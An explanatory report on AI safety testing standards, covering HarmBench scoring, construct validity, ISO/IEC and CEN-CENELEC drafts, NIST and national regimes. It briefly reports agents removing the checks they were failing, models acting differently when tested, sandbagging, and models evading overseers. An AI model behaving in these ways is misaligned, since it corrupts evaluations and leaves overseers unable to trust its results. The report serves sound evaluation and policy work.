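# International Standards for Testing AI Safety and the Role of Joint Research Between Countries

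## What counts as a standard for testing AI safety

AI safety testing measures what an advanced AI model can do that might cause harm, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards hold. AI companies test their own models before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators also test them. Their methods differ, and few are formal international standards, so a regulator cannot automatically rely on a result from another country's institute. Joint research, in which institutes from several countries design and run a test together, is one way to get a result that all of them can accept.

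The basic unit is the evaluation, which is a set of tasks for an AI model and a way of scoring its responses. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed items and fixed scoring that people reuse to compare models. People use these terms loosely, though. The *Best Practice* on automated evaluation notes that some people keep "evaluation" for the whole testing activity and call each set of tasks a benchmark. That document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of nine countries and the European Union that works on testing methods.

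### Following one test item

HarmBench is a benchmark of about 400 harmful requests, 67 of them about cybercrime. Suppose one of the 67 is a request for help breaking into a company's network. The evaluator's software sends the request to the model and stores the response. On HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that includes HarmBench, two other language models then grade the response on a five-point scale, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The leaderboard averages the two grades, averages again over all the items to get a HarmBench score, and combines that score with those from four other benchmarks into a single safety score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the leaderboard and counted an item as a pass only if both judges gave it the top grade. The models passed about two thirds of the HarmBench items under that rule.

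An evaluation protocol is the set of choices about the request, its wording, the model's settings, the number of attempts, the judges, the rubric and the cut-off. Two laboratories that differ on any of these are running different tests, even if both call the result a HarmBench score.

The result of a safety test can depend heavily on the judge and the rubric. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the prompts and scorers of five safety benchmarks and tested every combination on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, so all the scorers graded the same responses. On the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer rated 97% of responses unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rated 12% unsafe. The 97% is an outlier, because that scorer treats almost anything resembling an answer as unsafe, but the other three scorers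 still ranged from 29% to 45%. Neither scorer's rule is a mistake, but they define "unsafe" differently, and JailbreakBench's scorer counts a response as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details.

Overall, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because the experiment covered only 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the ranking. Models in the middle moved more, and one specialised for finance spanned nine positions depending on the combination of prompts and scorer.

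Even when judges agree perfectly, a score can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer word problems, and its metric is an exact match with the right answer. Either the task or the metric can be a poor measure of that reasoning, and "safety" is much harder to define than arithmetic. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

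HarmBench has a problem of this kind. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which models passed which items. They fitted a statistical model that assigns each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty, then used it to predict responses they had held back. With one ability per model, the best version had a prediction error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better). With three abilities, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, the error fell to 0.258. The overall score therefore averages over different abilities, and it can hide the fact that a model that reliably declines to reproduce a novel may be less reliable at refusing to help with the break-in.

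Safety scores also do not directly measure actual harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm people suffer.

### Kinds of evaluation

HarmBench measures refusals, which is only one of the things an evaluator might want to know about. The main kinds of test are these:

- Capability tests measure what a model can do, for instance whether it can answer expert questions in virology. A model may do badly because of a poor prompt, so evaluators adjust prompts, tools and settings until the test shows the level of ability they want to know about. This is capability elicitation.
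- Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and other protections hold. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and look for a way round them.
- Agent tests measure what a model does when it can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and take many steps towards a goal. Evaluators have to read the logs. The Network warns that models sometimes score well by looking up the answers online or removing the checks that they were failing.
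- Propensity tests measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as misleading its user. A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which is awkward for a test of natural behaviour.
- Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person to do something harmful, compared with what that person could manage anyway.

Uplift studies are the slowest and most expensive of these, since they need human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, a way of producing an organism such as a virus from its genetic code. One group had the internet, and the other had leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology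 Tasks* (2026), another uplift study, 57 participants instead answered questions and wrote code at a computer. This shows much more about how well novices can plan and analyse than about whether they can keep a cell culture alive.

A safeguard test and a capability test can use the same prompt and score the response in opposite ways. A model that refuses the request for help with a break-in passes the safeguard test. A capability test is meant to find out whether the model could help, which a refusal doesn't show. Evaluators therefore often turn the safeguards off for capability tests, and the Network advises them to record whether they did. A reader who sees only "the model scored 20% on cyber tasks" cannot tell whether the model failed the other tasks or refused to do them.

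### From a research method to a law

A test normally starts as a research method that one team builds, publishes and argues for. HarmBench started this way. The method's authority depends on the evidence for it, and any laboratory can change it.

A method becomes shared practice when several laboratories agree to use it. In December 2025, members of the Network met people from industry and technical organisations in San Diego. Their talks led to what NIST (2026), the US government's measurement agency, describes as a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. Such a consensus is not binding, and its influence comes from the standing of those who agreed to it.

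Published guidance records testing practice so that outsiders can follow it. In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and presents adoption as voluntary. In August 2026, NIST released a second draft, on how organisations can build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Evaluators face no penalty for ignoring such guidance unless a customer's contract requires them to follow it.

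A formal standard is usually defined more narrowly than the everyday word suggests. HZN, the Croatian national standards body, defines it as a document that people have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved, with rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use". Formal standards are voluntary, and their authority comes from the procedure that produces them. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the national standards bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on a new proposal. It needs a simple majority of the participating members, and at least five of them must nominate experts to do the work. According to an ISO planning guide, a later draft needs two thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against.

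A test is compulsory when a law or regulation requires it, either by prescribing the test directly or by referring to a standard. The European Union formalises the second approach through harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

The steps do not always come in this order. For example, NIST's draft guidance contributed to the Network's shared practice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, came out in July 2025, four months before ISO and its sister body IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published their overview of AI testing. The Network points out that the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external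 validity and reproducibility.

### A certificate for the company, a test for the model

A company can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI standard from 2023, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI. IEC (2023) describes the standard as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system. In practice, this includes defined roles, board-level awareness of AI risks and a record of who decided what. BSI, the British standards body, promotes certification but warns that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly cautions that the standard concerns organisational practices, while the EU AI Act targets individual AI systems and product safety.

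Two companies could both hold the certificate and still report very different results for the same behaviour. Each could have a written policy on testing before release, a manager responsible for it and an archive of results. Both could use the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, one with the ForbiddenQuestions scorer and the other with JailbreakBench's. The first company would report that 97% of the responses Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected were unsafe, and the second would report 12%. An auditor could find both management systems in good order, but the certificates would not show that the two figures describe the same behaviour, or whether that behaviour is acceptable.

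A testing standard deals with the test itself. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an overview from November of that year, applies existing software testing standards to AI systems. It covers how to choose tests according to risk, what to document, the types of test and how to measure their coverage. Its table of contents lists no prompt set or pass mark, so two laboratories could probably both follow it and still grade the break-in request differently. It is a Technical Specification rather than a full International Standard, a form ISO may use when a subject is "still under development", according to the reference article *International Organization for Standardization*.

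### Checking a product, once or many times

Writing a standard is separate from conformity assessment, which is the process of showing that a product, service or organisation meets the requirements. A fire extinguisher, for example, goes through several forms of conformity assessment. A laboratory sets off samples and measures how they perform, a certification body independent of the manufacturer issues a certificate, and an inspector regularly checks the extinguisher once it is installed. ISO writes standards for laboratories and inspectors but, according to its *Conformity assessment*, does not certify anything itself. According to ITU's *Conformity Assessment*, the case for making a scheme mandatory is stronger where the risks concern safety or health.

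If the manufacturer wants to sell the extinguisher abroad, the second country can either require all the tests again or accept the first laboratory's report. A mutual recognition agreement commits countries to accepting each other's results or certificates, so the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for the same test twice.

An AI developer can offer one model in dozens of countries on the same day, so each government must choose between testing it again and trusting someone else's test. Recognising another country's tests is harder for AI than for extinguishers. Laboratories that recognise each other's extinguisher tests know that they are measuring the same thing, but AI tests can be far from doing so, as the spread from 12% to 97% shows. The product may also vary, because the Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities,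 for example if one of them has compressed it to save money. A laboratory in one country may therefore have tested something that users in another country never get.

### Tests age faster than standards

The main difficulty is that standards are slow to develop and update. The ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, called that far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). An old ISO planning guide allows three years by default and up to two on the accelerated track. After publication, standards bodies typically review a standard only about once every five years. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* says AI standards will probably need updating more often.

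Tests can become outdated sooner than that. Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four HELM Safety benchmarks on refusing harmful requests no longer separated the models on the leaderboard, which passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. One of the three, the harmful part of XSTest, dates from 2024. If a committee had adopted it as a standard test that year and kept to the accelerated track, it would have published the standard in 2026 with a test that almost every model on the leaderboard passes.

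Faster committees would solve only part of this problem. According to a note in HZN's definition, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. There are few such results yet for the most advanced AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and adds that most AI risk management standards predate such systems.

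AI companies have also written their own safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and commit them to precautions if a model crosses one. A company can revise its framework without waiting for an international vote. But *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these frameworks with international risk standards and found that companies often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

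## Who writes the testing standards and what exists so far

The bodies that write rules for testing AI have very different powers, and the formal standards bodies have finished little on testing. ISO and IEC have published only one part of their series on testing AI, and the first European standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act covers how a company manages quality.

### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC develop AI standards in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Each body sends experts to help write the drafts and casts its country's vote. ANSI, the US standards organisation, runs the secretariat. Other international organisations can take part as liaisons, without a vote. An AI company or government testing institute that wants to change a draft therefore normally goes through its national body.

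By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. Many of the major standards listed in the data sheet cover terminology, data, transparency or management. ISO/IEC 42119 is the series devoted to testing.

ISO gives each project a stage code that shows how far the draft has got. The first two digits stand for the phase: 10 is a proposal, 20 preparation, 30 discussion in the committee, 40 a wider enquiry, 50 final approval and 60 publication. The last two digits give the position within that phase. A project enters a phase at 00, and numbers in the nineties mark a decision. For example, 20.00 means the committee has registered a new project, 50.92 means a final draft has gone back to the committee, and 60.60 means the standard has been published.

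The four parts of the series covered here are all Technical Specifications. A Technical Specification can skip the wider enquiry that a full International Standard goes through, and ISO generally hopes to turn it into a full standard once people have used it for a while. Members still vote on the final draft. For part 2 they had eight weeks, from 9 June to 4 August 2025, according to the draft's cover (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO's catalogue lists part 2's stage as "International Standard published", even though part 2 is a Technical Specification.

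ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, the overview of testing, on 3 November 2025. SC 42 wrote it with SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering, and it applies an older series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. A tester would choose tests aimed at a system's risks, such as training data that leave out some of the people who will use it. Part 2 adds tests for data quality and for the trained model to the usual software tests. It also turns some of the content of two documents in the older series, on test processes and test documentation, into requirements, so a laboratory that wants to follow part 2 will need copies of both.

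Part 3, on verification and validation, has taken much longer. ISO/IEC registered a project with the same scope, under a different number, in November 2022. Members voted on a final draft in the summer of 2025, and ISO/IEC sent it back to the committee in October (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC registered a second version for approval on 6 February 2026 and still listed it as a final draft in August 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

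Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. The 2025 draft of part 3 describes three ways to do this:

- Formal methods prove mathematically that a system has a certain property.
- Simulation runs the system in an artificial environment, such as virtual streets for a self-driving car.
- Evaluation covers statistical measures, including calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

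The draft's vocabulary can mislead readers who come from AI safety. It treats evaluation as a kind of analysis that "complements but does not involve testing", so what a government institute calls a safety test may count as evaluation rather than testing. The draft covers evaluation in less than a page, compared with about seven pages for formal methods. Benchmarking has an annex of about two pages, which is for information only and sets no requirements.

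Part 7 covers red teaming. ISO/IEC registered it on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, the German committee that follows the work still listed it as an approved project, which is ISO/IEC's label for this early stage. The planned guidance covers choosing objectives and lines of attack, running the exercise and reporting the findings. It would apply to every type of AI system, including agents, so it will probably stay general.

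Part 8 is the closest of the four to a test like HarmBench. Singapore proposed it to cover systems that use generative AI to respond to text prompts with text, such as chatbots and coding tools. The proposal describes current methods as fragmented and inconsistently applied, and reports that model developers are asking for standardisation. It covers benchmarking and red teaming, and cites the Network's joint tests as examples of how institutes combine the two. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still had it at stage 20.00.

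The proposal has two important limits. First, ISO/IEC restrict red teaming in part 8 to attacks made through prompts, which leaves out data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data. Second, part 8 will set out what a good assessment has to address without giving figures such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories could follow the finished document and still send the model different numbers of requests for help with a break-in. Leaving the figures out means the committee won't need to reopen the document each time models outgrow a benchmark, but it also means that part 8 alone will not make two countries' scores comparable.

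SC 42 has other drafts that involve measurement. ISO/IEC 23282 covers the evaluation of systems that process language, and part 8 is meant to rely on it where the two overlap. ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical methods for checking robustness, or how well a neural network copes with changes in its input. These drafts are mainly about whether a system does its job well, so a chatbot could pass a test of accuracy and still explain how to break into a computer network.

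### CEN, CENELEC and the European Commission

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies, as they do at ISO. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses also took part, and Japan and Canada sent observers.

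What sets JTC 21 apart from SC 42 is the Commission's part in the process. It works like this:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which they can accept or refuse.
2. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, where people in member countries can comment through their national bodies.
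4. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the last step gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a public authority that disagrees then has to prove its case.

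The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. The Commission issued a new request in June 2025, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It gives CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later, though a presentation published by the Council of the EU lists the new deadline as August 2026. The new request expires on 28 February 2027.

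The European Commission's standardisation request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards apply only to high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement. Companies that make general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act and can sign the code of practice instead of following these standards.

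Under the request, the standards must include, where applicable, testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. An auditor should then be able to check a result, which is much harder if a standard only tells companies to test "appropriately".

JTC 21 can also reuse ISO and IEC documents, but only if they fit the AI Act. The European Commission asked for a new European standard instead of ISO/IEC 42001 because it considers that document's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires. An international testing standard may also have to change before it can be used in European law.

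#### The attempt to speed up

By October 2025 the drafts were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and working groups would then give final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

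When the vote is skipped, comments that arrive during the enquiry wait for the next version of the standard, so the first edition could include a test method that an expert had already flagged as flawed. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC answered that the enquiry would stay open to everyone and that the measures were temporary.

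People outside the committee also objected to the process. The European Ombudsman looked into a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group concerned about how transparent and inclusive the work on AI standards was. ETUC reported that the Commission's representatives at the Copenhagen meeting blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Speeding up the work may not fix that shortage, because a smaller drafting group uses the same experts more efficiently but doesn't add new ones.

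#### Where the drafts stand

One of the ten subjects now has a standard with legal effect. EN 18286, on quality management, went to public enquiry first, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The standard changes fairly little for testing, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) promotes it as one that "changes everything". It sets requirements for how a company organises and documents its work on high-risk AI but, like ISO/IEC 42001, does not specify how an evaluator should measure a model.

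The others were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. The most relevant to testing are these:

- **Accuracy and robustness.** At the end of 2025 JTC 21 planned to send this draft to enquiry in February 2026 as the second part of prEN 18229. By July the Luxembourg data sheet gave that number to a draft on transparency and listed no accuracy and robustness draft among the major ones. The committee seems to have rearranged the series, and it is unclear how far this part has got.
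- **Cybersecurity.** The Commission reviewed an early version of prEN 18282 in late 2025 and wanted so many improvements that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. It deals with attacks such as inputs designed to make a model fail, and it is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a defence works. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* has a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, which already misses the accelerated target.
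- **Computer vision.** prEN 18281 covers how to measure the quality of a vision system's results and how to interpret the measurements.
- **Bias and datasets.** JTC 21 is writing one draft on measuring and managing bias and another on judging whether data are representative, complete and correct.

The risk management standard, which would set out what a company needs to test for, is also a draft. In December 2025, the group writing it was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

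The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### NIST and the US testing centre

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, has no power to make companies test their models. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's main web page on AI, describes its AI work as a combination of research, testing, guidelines and support for standards. NIST's experts can help write ISO standards, but ANSI casts the US vote on them.

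The US government's AI testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it the job of developing guidelines for the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it under a headline about "The Era of Super Intelligence". By 12 October the centre had its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its older work appears under all three names, and official accounts don't always use the name the centre had at the time. NIST, for example, credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024,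 when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute.

Control of the centre may be changing too. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

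The Reuters report does not name the officials, and the White House and the Commerce Department had not commented when it was published. CAISI evaluates frontier models and has a role in the government's framework for testing them before release. If the move goes ahead, a foreign institute that works with CAISI would be dealing with people much closer to the president's political staff, and might find it harder to tell a technical judgement from a policy one.

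NIST has also started to supply tests. In July 2026 it launched AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that provides exclusive data for grading how models perform in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Once a benchmark is public, developers may train on its items by accident or on purpose, and the score then partly measures memory. Exclusive data can prevent this, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions, so another country would have to trust their quality or arrange access with NIST.

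### The Network

Government bodies from ten members set up the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name in December 2025. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute presents the name change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation.

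As the Network's coordinator for 2026, the UK promised to turn the members' shared lessons into more detailed guidance on good practice by the end of the year. The Network can publish guidance much faster than ISO because it does not need ballots, but the guidance is not binding.

The Network's membership is also narrower than SC 42's, since China takes part in SC 42 but not in the Network. Before a method that the Network's members agree on could become an ISO standard, it would still need support from countries that did not help develop it. The Network's members also have different aims. NIST describes American participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and intends to keep advocating for US interests there. The UK institute emphasizes building trust in systems that people develop and use across borders. These aims could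 easily conflict over which risks to test for, though they are compatible on questions such as how to report a margin of error.

### Industry and professional bodies

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It tests chatbots with prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and weapons of mass destruction, and grades them on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. AILuminate is one of the few tools or documents mentioned here that give an evaluator actual prompts and a final grade. It has no formal status, and it tests a chatbot's safeguards rather than its capabilities.

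The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, addresses the dangerous capabilities that AILuminate leaves out. It publishes reports on how its members test for biological and cyber risks. Its members know the models better than any standards committee does, but they also have an interest in how strict the tests are.

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, writes its own standards. Its main contribution to the documents above is the 29119 software testing series, which it publishes with ISO and IEC. Part 2 depends on that series.

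The United States may add another standards body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a White House plan involving six frontier developers. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and the president's lead on AI, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If they do, American companies could have a testing standard they wrote themselves long before ISO finishes parts 7 and 8.

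### What is finished and what is missing

The table gives the latest known status of each document. Several of the ISO and European projects may have changed status since the summer of 2026.

| Body | Document | Status | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 and SC 7 | TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Choosing, running and documenting tests of AI systems | Voluntary |
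| ISO/IEC SC 42 | TS 42119-3 | Second final draft, August 2026 | Formal methods, simulation and evaluation | None yet |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | TS 42119-7 | Registered project, August 2026 | Red teaming of any AI system | None yet |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | TS 42119-8 | Registered project, June 2026 | Quality and safety of text systems built on generative AI | None yet |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | 23282 | In development, July 2026 | Accuracy of language-processing systems | None yet |
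| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 | Quality management at providers of high-risk AI | Voluntary, with presumption of compliance |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | prEN 18281 | Draft, July 2026 | Accuracy of computer vision systems | None yet |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began May 2026 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI | None yet |
| NIST | AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmark evaluations | Voluntary guidance |
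| NIST | AI Technology Evaluation | Launched July 2026 | Model performance in selected areas | Not a standard |
| The Network | Consensus on automated evaluations | Published February 2026 | Good practice in designing and reporting evaluations | Not binding |
| MLCommons | AILuminate | In use | Chatbots' responses to hazardous prompts | Not a formal standard |

No formal standard yet sets out a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice produce a virus or carrying out a cyberattack. A laboratory could use part 2 to plan and document such a test, but it would have to find the tasks, the graders and the threshold for concern elsewhere. The European drafts will not supply such a test soon, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and these capabilities are found mostly in general-purpose models.

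Agents are in a similar position. Part 8 covers only systems that take in text and return text, while an agent might search the web, write a program and run it before anyone reads its output. Part 7 could cover the red teaming of agents in general terms. Researchers may not know enough yet to standardize much more than that. The Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but UK AISI lists how to do this as an open question.

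Loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, has no standard test either. The closest drafts are the standards on human oversight that SC 42 and JTC 21 are each writing, which cover how people monitor an AI system and step in when something goes wrong. An evaluator assessing loss of control also needs to know whether the model would try to evade the people overseeing it, and there is only research on that question.

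## How national testing rules differ and what the differences cost

A developer that releases one model worldwide faces different tests in each major market. The EU expects developers to test their most advanced models for large-scale risks and report to the European Commission. The US government tests models for hacking ability with a classified benchmark. China's national standard mostly covers the content of chatbots' answers to the public. The rules overlap in only a few places, so a developer can reuse some of its evidence but has to run many tests again.

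| | EU Code of Practice | US voluntary framework | China's generative AI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators | The federal government | The service provider, with outside laboratories and regulators able to use the same method |
| When | Before release, and again when the model or its risks change | Up to 30 days before the developer gives trusted partners access | For registration, and after important updates |
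| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Cyberattacks | 31 types of content, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy |
| Pass mark | The developer sets and justifies its own | Classified | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Who sees the result | The Commission's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The government, under unpublished terms | The authorities that register services |

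### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would affect about 5 to 15 companies, and also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

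These companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show compliance in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

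Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as the evaluator ran it. Evidence could include a large enough sample, a check that the test items weren't in the training data, and repeated runs under different conditions.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer could document how the test environment differs from real use.
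- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer could ask an outside laboratory to repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office what it needs to check it.

The code gives these kinds of evidence only as examples and doesn't specify how large a sample must be. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers more detailed advice for benchmarks and uplift studies but has no legal status. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed a fourth quality, portability, which arguably matters most to a second country that wants to use the test, but Appendix 3 does not include it.

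Appendix 3 also requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios could. For example, if a criminal group could plausibly fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking tools, the testers need to try that. They also have to reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

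Independent evaluators usually have to test the model as well. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without independent evaluators if it started looking for them early and still found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The code sets no common pass mark. Each developer defines risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, explains which tiers are acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something. Two developers could therefore get the same result on a cyber test, make different release decisions, and both comply with the code.

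The developer sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to describe the tests and the scoring, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer can redact only what national security law requires. This gives European officials much more to check than a score alone would.

The rules for high-risk systems deal with a specific product, for example whether hiring software is accurate, robust and secure. In most cases, the provider of a stand-alone system does the assessment itself. The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European standards were late, and amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) gives the dates that the legislators agreed in May:

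- Stand-alone high-risk systems have to comply from 2 December 2027.
- High-risk AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys, has to comply from 2 August 2028.

According to a European Union briefing from March 2026, the Commission originally proposed to start the rules 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, with these dates as the latest possible. Because the dates are now fixed, the duties will begin even if a standard is missing. Some standards may not arrive until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, and the Commission has been drafting non-binding guidelines in case they are later still. The guidelines would help companies understand what to do but wouldn't give the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

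### The US government's classified test

The US framework began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, sets out the main steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and choose the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
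2. A developer can ask the government whether its model crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.
3. If the model does cross it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

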